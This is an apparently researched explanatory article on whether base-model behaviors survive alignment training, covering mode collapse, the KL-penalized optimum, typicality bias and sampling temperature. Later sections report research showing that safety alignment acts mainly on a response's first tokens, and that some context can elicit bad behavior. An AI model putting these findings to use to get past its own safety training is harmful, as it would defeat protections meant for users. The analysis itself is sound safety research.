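# How Far Base-Model Behaviors Survive Alignment Training

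## What alignment training does to a language model's outputs

Alignment training turns a language model from a general continuer of text into an assistant that follows instructions, gives answers people rate highly and refuses harmful requests. It also narrows what the model writes, so that many kinds of response the model once produced freely become rare or stop appearing. Researchers disagree about whether the training removes these behaviors from the model or only makes them improbable. The difference matters because an improbable behavior, harmful or harmless, could return under other conditions.

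### From base model to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal parameters, called weights, to raise the probability it assigns to the tokens that actually came next. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model.

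In pretraining text, similar openings continue in many ways. A question on the web may be followed by a good answer, a wrong answer, a joke, an insult or ten more questions. To predict such text well, a model must spread its probability over all of these, roughly in proportion to how often each occurs. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses to a prompt, and a mode is a kind of response that gets a noticeable share of that probability. For most open-ended prompts, a base model has many modes, and plenty of them are useless to someone who wants help. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, note that an untuned model given a question tends to repeat it, add further questions, supply related context, or answer in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

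Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the base model to predict those answers. Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge which of two responses is better, and developers train a separate reward model to predict such judgments. The language model then generates responses, and training shifts it toward those that score well. A penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model on a fixed set of compared pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

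Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. This stage is meant to improve skill more than conduct, but much of the current debate over what training can add to a base model concerns this stage.

### Mode collapse

Repeated requests for a joke show the narrowing. In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked ChatGPT about a thousand times for a joke, using ten different wordings and a fresh conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes it returned, 909 were identical to one of 25, and the four most frequent made up about half of the total. The most frequent, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times. The same pattern appears in *Diversity in Large Language Models under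 Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which prints ten answers from a fine-tuned model to a request for a funny joke. Seven of them are versions of just two jokes, one about scientists who don't trust atoms and one about a chicken at a séance.

Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this concentration of an aligned model's outputs on a few modes. Neither set of jokes includes any from a base model for comparison. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 publish a checkpoint after every stage of training, which let Karouzos, Tan and Aletras make such a comparison in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). They drew sixteen stories for each writing prompt and estimated how many were effectively different, which was 6.9 for the base model and about 2.6 for the finished assistants. A judging model nevertheless rated the assistants' stories better in more than 97% of comparisons,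 so the training that reduced variety also improved quality.

The term "mode collapse" entered the discussion of language models with Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus. It compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, an earlier base model. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 leaned heavily toward 97. Janus at first blamed RLHF, but added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, disputed that RLHF was especially to blame, and a reply to it argued that reinforcement learning has a long record of such collapses. Results from the Olmo 3 checkpoints make it hard to attribute the effect to any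 one method. In the model's reasoning line, Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning alone had removed 62% of the base model's diversity, averaged over fifteen tasks.

### Reweighting, erasure or creation

There are three accounts of what alignment training does. On the reweighting account, it changes the probabilities of behaviors the base model already had, without removing or adding any. On the erasure account, it removes the knowledge or mechanism behind some behaviors, so the model could regain them only by learning them again. On the creation account, it builds behaviors the base model did not have.

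Janus's post already contains some evidence for reweighting. Where text-davinci-002 put nearly all its probability on one word, the next most likely words were mostly still sensible, though their probabilities were close to zero. Janus did not conclude that training had simply sharpened the old distribution, because the model's ranking of random numbers looked unrelated to davinci's. But OpenAI probably did not make text-davinci-002 from davinci, so that comparison is inexact.

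*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the reweighting account its best-known form. Its Superficial Alignment Hypothesis holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without preference tuning. Across 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. The model could hold a conversation even though the 1,000 examples included no dialogues, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this. Lin and colleagues then provided more direct support by comparing base and aligned models token by token.

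*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that the LIMA experiment shows superficial means can align a model to some degree, but not how superficial alignment is. A thousand examples may be enough to produce a good assistant, while a much larger training program with a reward model does something more thorough. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody had defined the hypothesis's terms "knowledge" and "capabilities". Critics could therefore take the slow gains from ever more fine-tuning data as a refutation, while supporters took the quick early gains as proof. They instead measure a task by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many otherwise difficult tasks, access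 to a pretrained model makes that program short. Both versions concern where an assistant's abilities come from, so neither implies that everything else in the base model survives.

Work on reasoning also supports reweighting. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarizes evidence that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each gets one attempt at a problem, but that the base models often catch up when both get a large number of attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched the single-attempt results of reinforcement learning by changing only how the base model was sampled.

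Karouzos and colleagues found evidence that leans toward erasure. When they suppressed the written-out reasoning of the Olmo 3 reasoning models, variety did not return at any stage of training. They conclude that the collapse lies in the weights and that changes at the time of use cannot fix it alone. This falls short of showing erasure, because altered probabilities are also stored in the weights, and the failure of one change of format does not rule out others. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried a different change in *Verbalized Sampling*. They asked aligned models for several responses together with their probabilities, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity on creative writing.

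The clearest case of training creating a new behavior comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model from scratch on a made-up grammar in which each step applies one rule for rewriting a string of symbols. They then rewarded it only for well-formed solutions that ended in the right symbol. On the two hardest levels, where the step-by-step route was too long for the model's token limit, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved them within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine several rules the base model had already learned into single valid steps of a kind absent from its pretraining data.

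Whether that counts as creation depends on the definition. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base theirs on a model's "accessible support", the behaviors it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. They call training reweighting if it shifts probability within that set and creation if it enlarges the set. Qu argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the outcome depends on what each base model can already do. One round of training could then reweight some behaviors and create others.

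### Four senses of "still there"

Saying that a behavior survives alignment training can mean that the model still assigns it some probability, that it returns when the context changes, that its internal mechanism is intact, or that the model relearns it faster than it would learn it from scratch. Each sense requires a different test, and a behavior can survive in one sense but not in another.

The weakest form of survival is for a behavior to keep some probability. Li and Liu note that the arithmetic that turns a model's computations into probabilities gives many token sequences a value above zero, and Qu adds that no finite number of samples can distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) show that reinforcement learning can fail to recover a behavior with so little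 probability left. They trained models away from a film quotation until its probability was nearly zero, then rewarded them for producing it word for word. The models never produced the quotation, so they never received the reward and never relearned the quotation. An unmodified model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to produce it reliably after a delay of about 40 training steps, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% failed. The result is specific to all-or-nothing rewards. Clay and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach behaviors with negligible initial probability if the reward also gives credit for near misses.

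A behavior can also be nearly absent in one context and common in another. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes about machine learning, it stopped repeating the scarecrow joke and produced new ones, including one about a neural network that goes to therapy for overfitting. Zhang and colleagues give a more exact example, in which models asked to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was instead asked for states with their probabilities, its figures, averaged over ten trials, came close to the frequencies of state names in RedPajama, a pretraining corpus used as a stand-in for the model's own. Because the model was stating frequencies rather than answering at those frequencies, the result is clearer evidence that the information survived than that the behavior did.

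Nobody can infer the state of a model's internal mechanism from its outputs. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations as a hypothesis tied to particular models and interventions. In Qu's experiments with small models, some checkpoints reliably carried out every component step of a task but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning did not help them. Those skills had never been joined, which is different from a behavior that training has suppressed, but in both cases working components do not guarantee the output. Conversely, Qu notes that a model that solves a task while failing tests of the skills it supposedly needs may be using another strategy or a memorized answer.

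Fast relearning is better evidence that a behavior survived alignment training if the model is compared with a similar pretrained model that never had the behavior, rather than with a network that starts from random weights. Pretraining speeds up the learning of many things, including things the model has never done, so learning faster than a random network is weak evidence that one particular behavior survived. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to adapt Olmo 3 7B to grade-school mathematics, the best score they could reach was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from the pretrained model.

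### The attribution problem

When a behavior appears after an intervention, the intervention may have uncovered or produced it. For example, the Olmo 3 developers started one assistant from a checkpoint that had already lost most of its diversity and fine-tuned it on broader data. The model regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The diversity score does not show whether the old variety resurfaced or the new examples, which came from several other models, introduced different variety. Karouzos and colleagues think the data is the likely cause, but add that retraining a collapsed model has dynamics of its own.

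Abdulsalam and colleagues describe the same difficulty for new skills. In an ordinary language model, it is usually unclear whether a behavior was absent before training, merely improbable, or present in the pretraining data all along. They could tell because they had generated all the data themselves. Other researchers need a control, and the natural one is the original base model, sampled many times on the same prompts. If the recovered behavior matches the base model's in content and proportion, the intervention more likely uncovered it than created it. A rise in variety alone is much weaker evidence. A model that never learned the behavior can serve as a second control, because if the behavior appears there after the intervention, the intervention must have helped create it.

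The size of the intervention also helps show how much ability the model already had. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised Olmo 3 32B's score on grade-school mathematics to 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, while none of their untuned models scored above 29.6%. A program that short can't contain the arithmetic and English that the problems require, so most of the ability must have been in the model already. They needed about six gigabytes to bring the smaller SmolLM3 to its best score on the same problems. That is large enough for the training to have added something, although a shorter program that nobody has found may exist.

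Outsiders often cannot compare a commercial assistant with its base model. Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 of ChatGPT's most frequent jokes on the internet, which suggests that they came from pretraining. Without access to the base model, they could not measure how many other jokes it would have produced.

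## What the training objectives predict

Even without a base model to compare against, one can work out what a training method would do to one if the training succeeded completely. For preference tuning with a KL penalty, a short formula shows that training would only reweight the base model's outputs. Other parts of alignment training either have no such formula or have an optimum that protects the base model's behaviors much less.

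### The optimum of KL-penalized training

Let x be a prompt, y a complete response, and r(x,y) the reward for that response. Let π_ref(y|x) be the probability of y under the reference model, which is the model as it stood when preference tuning began. RLHF looks for a new distribution π that maximizes

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where developers choose β to set how much a departure from the reference costs. The distribution that does best is

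π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a single number for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every response starts from its old probability, and training multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = β log(π∗/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so only π∗ maximizes the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the same result as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

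The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so the optimal policy π∗ leaves some probability on every response that the reference model could give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this as a corollary and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. That conclusion is too strong in practice, because a distribution can put 99.99% of its probability on one response and still leave a little for all the others. Conversely, *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that no finite reward can give probability to a response that had none under the reference model.

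The formula is more informative about odds. Dividing π∗ for response a by π∗ for response b cancels Z(x):

π∗(a|x) / π∗(b|x) = π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x) · exp((r(x,a) − r(x,b))/β)

If two responses earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the scarecrow joke and twenty others scored equally well, the model would keep telling them in the old proportions. But small differences in reward can change the odds a lot. With β at 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's odds relative to another by about 148. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that errors in the reward model also have an exponential effect.

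The formula implies that any unequal reward pulls a model away from its starting distribution, and Yuan and colleagues tested this. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on human-written answers from Reddit and StackExchange, weighting the answers by how much other people liked them. The stronger the weighting, the less probability the models gave to unseen human answers, compared with models trained on equal weights. This happened whether the weights favored popular or unpopular answers, and randomly shuffled weights reduced the probability at least as much. DPO had a similar effect on a model they had first fitted to human answers, which then matched human preferences better but human writing less well.

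### Typicality bias

On this account, mode collapse among equally good responses needs a further cause. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters prefer familiar text. They model the reward as the response's true usefulness plus α · log π_ref(y|x), where α measures how strongly raters favor text that the base model finds probable. With that reward in the formula, the optimum becomes

π∗(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

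The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and training makes already probable responses even more likely relative to equally useful but less probable ones.

Suppose a base model gives four replies that raters find equally useful, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and α is twice β, so γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001. Dividing these by their sum, 0.1, gives the aligned model's probabilities, which are 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The rarest reply falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, although raters find it as useful as the others.

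To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, they tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

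The HelpSteer result is good evidence that raters favor probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so regardless of merit, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more helpful and more probable. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality as the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is 100 times as large for a 100-token response. With β at 0.1, an α of 0.57 would give a γ of 6.7 without conversion, but about 1.06 after conversion for 100-token responses. Even this small excess over 1 can matter, because the probabilities of long responses differ enormously. If two 100-token responses differ by 0.5 in average log-probability per token, the extra exponent multiplies the odds between them by about 17.

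### Temperature for whole responses and for single tokens

If alignment training has raised the base distribution to a power, the inverse power should restore it. Whole-response temperature does this by raising the probability of every complete response to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the example above, temperature 3 takes the cube root of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01, and rescaling restores the original probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

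The recovery is exact only among equally useful responses. For example, a mode might have 20% of the base model's probability and a reward 8β below that of everything else, with no typicality bias. Training multiplies its odds of 1 to 4 by exp(−8), which leaves it with a probability of about 1 in 12,000, so 100 draws would have less than a 1% chance of including it. Whole-response temperature 2 takes the square root of the odds, which raises the mode's probability to about 0.9% and the chance of seeing it in 100 draws to about 60%. (This assumes that the mode and the alternative to it each consist of a single response, or of the same number of equally likely responses.) The mode is then easy to find but still far below its original 20%. Raising the temperature further would bring it closer, but would also flatten differences in probability that the base model had, including those between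 sense and nonsense.

A language model's temperature setting flattens the probabilities one token at a time, not across whole responses. Suppose a base model can produce five equally useful jokes. One begins with "Why" and has probability 1/3, and four begin with "A" and have probability 1/6 each. With γ at 2, alignment training raises the first to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/8 each. Applying temperature 2 to whole responses restores the original probabilities. Applying it token by token changes nothing if the word after "A" determines which of the four jokes follows. After training, the model is equally likely to begin with "Why" or "A", the four continuations of "A" are also equally likely, and flattening doesn't change equal probabilities.

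*Power-SMC* (2026) explains that the two methods differ because ordinary temperature rescales at every token, while the whole-response version rescales once, over all complete responses. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that they agree only if the rescaling factors along a response multiply to the same number for every response, which is rarely true of a real model. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes what ordinary temperature lacks as a correction for the continuations that each token makes possible. At the last token, no continuations remain, so the two methods coincide. These papers use the result to sharpen a base model's distribution, but the same algebra holds for flattening one.

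Exact whole-response temperature would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses, which is infeasible. *Reasoning with Sampling* approximates it by repeatedly redrawing parts of a response and accepting or rejecting each new version according to the probability of the whole response. Ordinary temperature is enough when a single token determines which mode a response belongs to. In the second example, if the first token determines this and has only two candidates, temperature 2 at that token also gives 0.9%. How well simple changes to sampling can work therefore depends partly on where in a response alignment training changed the probabilities.

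### Why training may change mainly the early tokens

The rule about odds also applies to responses that share an opening. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, most ways of finishing it earn about the same reward, so the optimum barely changes their relative probabilities. After a harmful opening, a continuation that breaks off and refuses may earn far more reward than one that carries on, in which case the optimum makes breaking off more likely. A model at the optimum would therefore differ from its reference at late tokens wherever those tokens affect the reward. If a trained model differs mainly at the start even when late tokens affect the reward, the explanation must lie in how training proceeds.

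In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the weights. They assume that the base model has a property they call autoregressive consistency. Given a harmful request and the first part of a response, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, the model gives each next token of that response a probability above 1 − ε after some position, where ε is small.

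A model that already assigns the right token a probability of 99% has little left to learn about it. Lyu and colleagues show that, after the position where a model becomes confident, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is smaller than C · √(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the model's raw scores for tokens. The late tokens therefore contribute little to the total gradient in either supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Because a language model uses the same weights at every position, training on the early tokens also changes the weights used for the late ones, but the late probabilities respond weakly to these changes. A theorem extends the argument from one training step to many and shows that the late probabilities end up close to the base model's.

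The theorem requires a learning rate small enough to limit the total distance the weights can move, so it may not cover a long or aggressive training run. The measurements also support the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and computed the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to each successive token. The probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then leveled off around 0.5 rather than near 1. The researchers argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well, and call the result a "soft empirical analogue" of the assumption. The measurements fit the general idea, but at ε = 0.5 the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound implies no weakening of the gradient for these models.

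The argument also covers only text that becomes predictable once it has begun, as a refusal does. A short story can remain unpredictable at every sentence, so the argument gives no reason to expect that training for better fiction would concentrate its changes in the opening words.

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also trace the pattern to weak gradients at late positions, but for another reason. They argue that the training signal fades with position because later tokens depend on more context and early tokens influence every prediction that follows. They think safety training starts to change the model's preferences throughout the response but doesn't finish. As a marker of unfinished learning, they use "base-favored tokens", to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. In harmful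 contexts, they counted about 45 of these at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onward, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

These counts are hard to interpret. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so wherever the models differ, the base model must assign some tokens a higher probability than the assistant does. The counts also fall with position, but that could be only because the two models become more alike. Bach and colleagues attribute the early base-favored tokens to competition between old and new preferences, and the late ones to a lack of training signal, but the counts alone can't distinguish these causes. They also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 assistant, so some of the differences may not come from alignment.

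The two explanations make different predictions about a surprising token late in a training response, such as one that starts a sudden turn from compliance to refusal. Lyu and colleagues' account predicts a strong gradient, because the base model assigned the token a low probability, while Bach and colleagues' account predicts that its late position would still weaken the signal. Both accounts predict that the KL divergence between base and aligned models shrinks along a response, which researchers have measured directly.

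### Behaviors as parts of a mixture

The closed-form optimum describes responses to one prompt at a time, so a behavior with a tiny probability in one context may be common in another. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) state conditions under which such a context must exist. In their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, every sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for a behavior such as politeness, and a model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and alignment training lowers the weight of the ill-behaved one.

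Their main theorem rests on three assumptions. The ill-behaved component must have a weight above zero. Its average score must stay below some negative level whatever text comes before. And the two components must remain distinguishable, meaning that after any amount of ill-behaved text, their predictions for the next sentence still differ, on average, by at least a fixed KL divergence. Under these assumptions, some context will make the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved component. The reasoning is again Bayesian. Text typical of one component is evidence for that component, and enough evidence overcomes any starting weight except zero.

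The theorem thus separates improbable behaviors from erased ones more sharply than the closed-form optimum does. But it also assumes that the model contains a component that keeps behaving badly in every context, and an aligned model may give a harmful sentence a tiny probability without containing one. Training a model to recover after a bad start could remove such a component without reducing any sentence's probability to zero.

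Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used versions of Llama 2 (2023) fine-tuned to behave badly as stand-ins for the ill-behaved component. They roughly estimated that component's starting weight at between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. In their experiments, the ill-behaved stand-in was about five times as distinguishable from the chat model as from the pretrained model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behavior rarer but more distinct, which would make it easier for context to bring out. The framework assumes the model's weights are fixed. A separate theorem, on elasticity, deals with further training.

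### Where the formula stops applying

The guarantee that nothing falls to zero covers only responses the reference model can give, and in RLHF that model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already. Monteiro Paes and colleagues, for example, use the term "base model" for a model that has had both pretraining and fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning normally has no KL penalty, and its optimum is the distribution that the example answers came from. At this optimum, a response that the base model could give but that distribution excludes has a probability of exactly zero. Any probability it keeps in practice is due to training starting from the base model's weights and stopping before the optimum. Much of the loss may occur during supervised fine-tuning, as it did in the Olmo 3 reasoning line.

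Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty (β = 0) doesn't protect base-model behaviors either. The optimum puts all the probability on the responses with the highest reward. Any split among those responses is equally good, so a model that always repeats one of them scores as well as a varied one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to this objective and describes the KL penalty as a way to counter it that needs careful tuning. However, the penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a set limit. A model whose training stops early has not reached any optimum, and what it retains depends on the path training took.

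DPO has the same optimum as RLHF in theory, but its loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference model. The loss can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement". *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large drops in the probability of both responses, including on test data.

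A drop of this kind can be consistent with the closed-form optimum, because a preferred response can have a higher reward than the rejected one and still lose probability if many other responses have higher rewards than both. Where the probability sometimes goes is harder to reconcile with the formula. In experiments with one prompt and one-token answers, *Unintentional Unalignment* found that when the preferred and rejected tokens were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one, and no sensible reward function would score those tokens highly.

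Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence from the starting model, for a summarization task and a safety task. Models trained with DPO, or with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, fell well short of this limit at every divergence tested. They could have earned the same reward while changing less, so the reward does not explain all of the change. Best-of-N sampling did come close to the limit. It does not train the model, but draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. At the largest divergence, it needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt.

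The objective also does very little to preserve rare behaviors. In the second worked example, the optimum keeps the disfavored mode at 1 in 12,000. Removing it would lower the objective by only about 0.00008β, far too little to have a noticeable effect in ordinary training. Reinforcement learning will also seldom sample a response that rare, so its probability will depend mostly on side effects of training on other responses, which could push it well above or below the value in the formula.

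## Comparing the outputs of base and aligned models

When a developer releases both a base model and its aligned version, researchers can measure how alignment training changed the output distribution. They can give both models the same text and compare their next-token probabilities, or have each model write a response and compare the responses. Both comparisons show a large overlap between the models. It is harder to tell from this overlap how much of the base model's behavior survives, because two models can agree on nearly every token and still write very different responses.

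### Agreement token by token

Lin and colleagues used aligned models to answer 1,000 queries, always taking the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same query and partial answer, and checked where it ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position unshifted if the token also ranked first in the base model, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, both from 2023, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and just under 8% were shifted. Two other pairs of models of the same size, whose aligned versions were produced by supervised fine-tuning alone, had similarly low shares of shifted positions.

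The shifted tokens were mostly related to style and caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "cannot" and "sorry". In one answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the figures for the breed's weight and length were unshifted. The models also differed less later in the response. Soon after the fifth token, the aligned model's choice ranked on average among the base model's top five, and the probability the base model gave it kept rising. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in an assistant's answers comes mainly from pretraining, while their style comes from alignment training.

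Their method makes the two models look more alike than they would if each wrote on its own. The base model always predicts the next token from the aligned model's partial answer, and an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" is a strong sign that a helpful answer follows. Agreement after that shows that the base model can continue such an answer, not that it would have begun one. The method also compares ranks rather than probabilities. If the base model gives a token 30% and the aligned model gives it 99%, the position counts as unshifted, even though this kind of sharpening produces mode collapse. The study is therefore better evidence about the models' knowledge than about the variety of their outputs.

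The differences don't fade in every kind of trained model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied the same method to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. They compared it with a small base model and a small instruction-following model. The share of positions where the most probable tokens differed fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then climbed back to about 0.3 and stayed there. Most mismatches came at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The reasoning model had about twenty times as many parameters as the other two, but size can't be the main cause, because a reasoning model as small as those two, trained on similar data, matched the large one from the beginning.

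### Examples instead of training

If alignment training mainly selects a style, a few examples of that style should turn a base model into a passable assistant. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a prompt containing general instructions and three sample questions answered in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The base Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 without examples and 4.33 with them, close to the 4.47 of its chat version. With the prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B scored slightly higher than their aligned versions (4.63 against 4.44, and 4.74 against 4.67).

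The result held up less well on other models and another test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, a benchmark that scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Lin and colleagues had also tested the models in the first two rows below.

| Model | Base with URIAL, first turn | Aligned, first turn | Base with URIAL, second turn | Aligned, second turn |
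|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The URIAL prompt nearly closes the gap for the first two models but leaves a wide gap for the others, especially in the second turn, partly because it contains no two-turn examples. When Zhao and colleagues added some, the second-turn score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still below its aligned version's 7.73. Adding more single-turn examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

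Success in such tests is stronger evidence than failure, because three examples can't teach a base model much, whereas a low score may only mean that the prompt was poor. Sampling settings also affect scores. Zhao and colleagues found that the base version of Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 6.61 with no examples when they took its most probable token each time and penalized repetition, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Some of the apparent effect of the examples therefore came from avoiding the base model's less probable tokens.

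### Refusals and the first few tokens

Safety training is a harder test of the idea that alignment changes only style, because its purpose is to change what a model will do. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) paired each of 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer written by another model, then computed the KL divergence between the aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at each token of those answers. The divergence was far higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, as expected if training gradients are weak at later tokens. An aligned model that is already some way into a harmful answer therefore predicts the next token much as its base model does.

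Bach and colleagues found a similar decline in per-token divergence in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. The divergence between two models' whole responses is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over the responses the aligned model writes. If these figures held for such responses, the first five tokens of a 100-token response would contribute 9 and the other 95 would contribute 47.5. Safety training can therefore affect each token most at the start of a response even though most of the total change comes later.

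Qi and colleagues also tested how much of an aligned model's safety a base model gains when its response starts with a refusal. Without a fixed opening, the Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, and the Gemma-7B base model to 85.4%. When the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the most effective of five refusal openings, and let the base model continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With the least effective opening, they fell to 16.4% and 14.1%. The aligned versions, without a fixed opening, had rates of 0% and 2.1%.

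Base models thus already refuse requests. In pretraining, a model learns that text that begins by declining a request seldom goes on to fulfill it. To match an aligned model's safety scores, alignment training would need to do little more than make refusal openings likely. Consistent with this, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

But the experiment supplied a refusal for every request, so a base model that continued it has not shown that it can tell which requests to refuse and which to answer. That ability could be a large part of what safety training adds, and tests that use only harmful instructions can't measure it.

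### The branching factor

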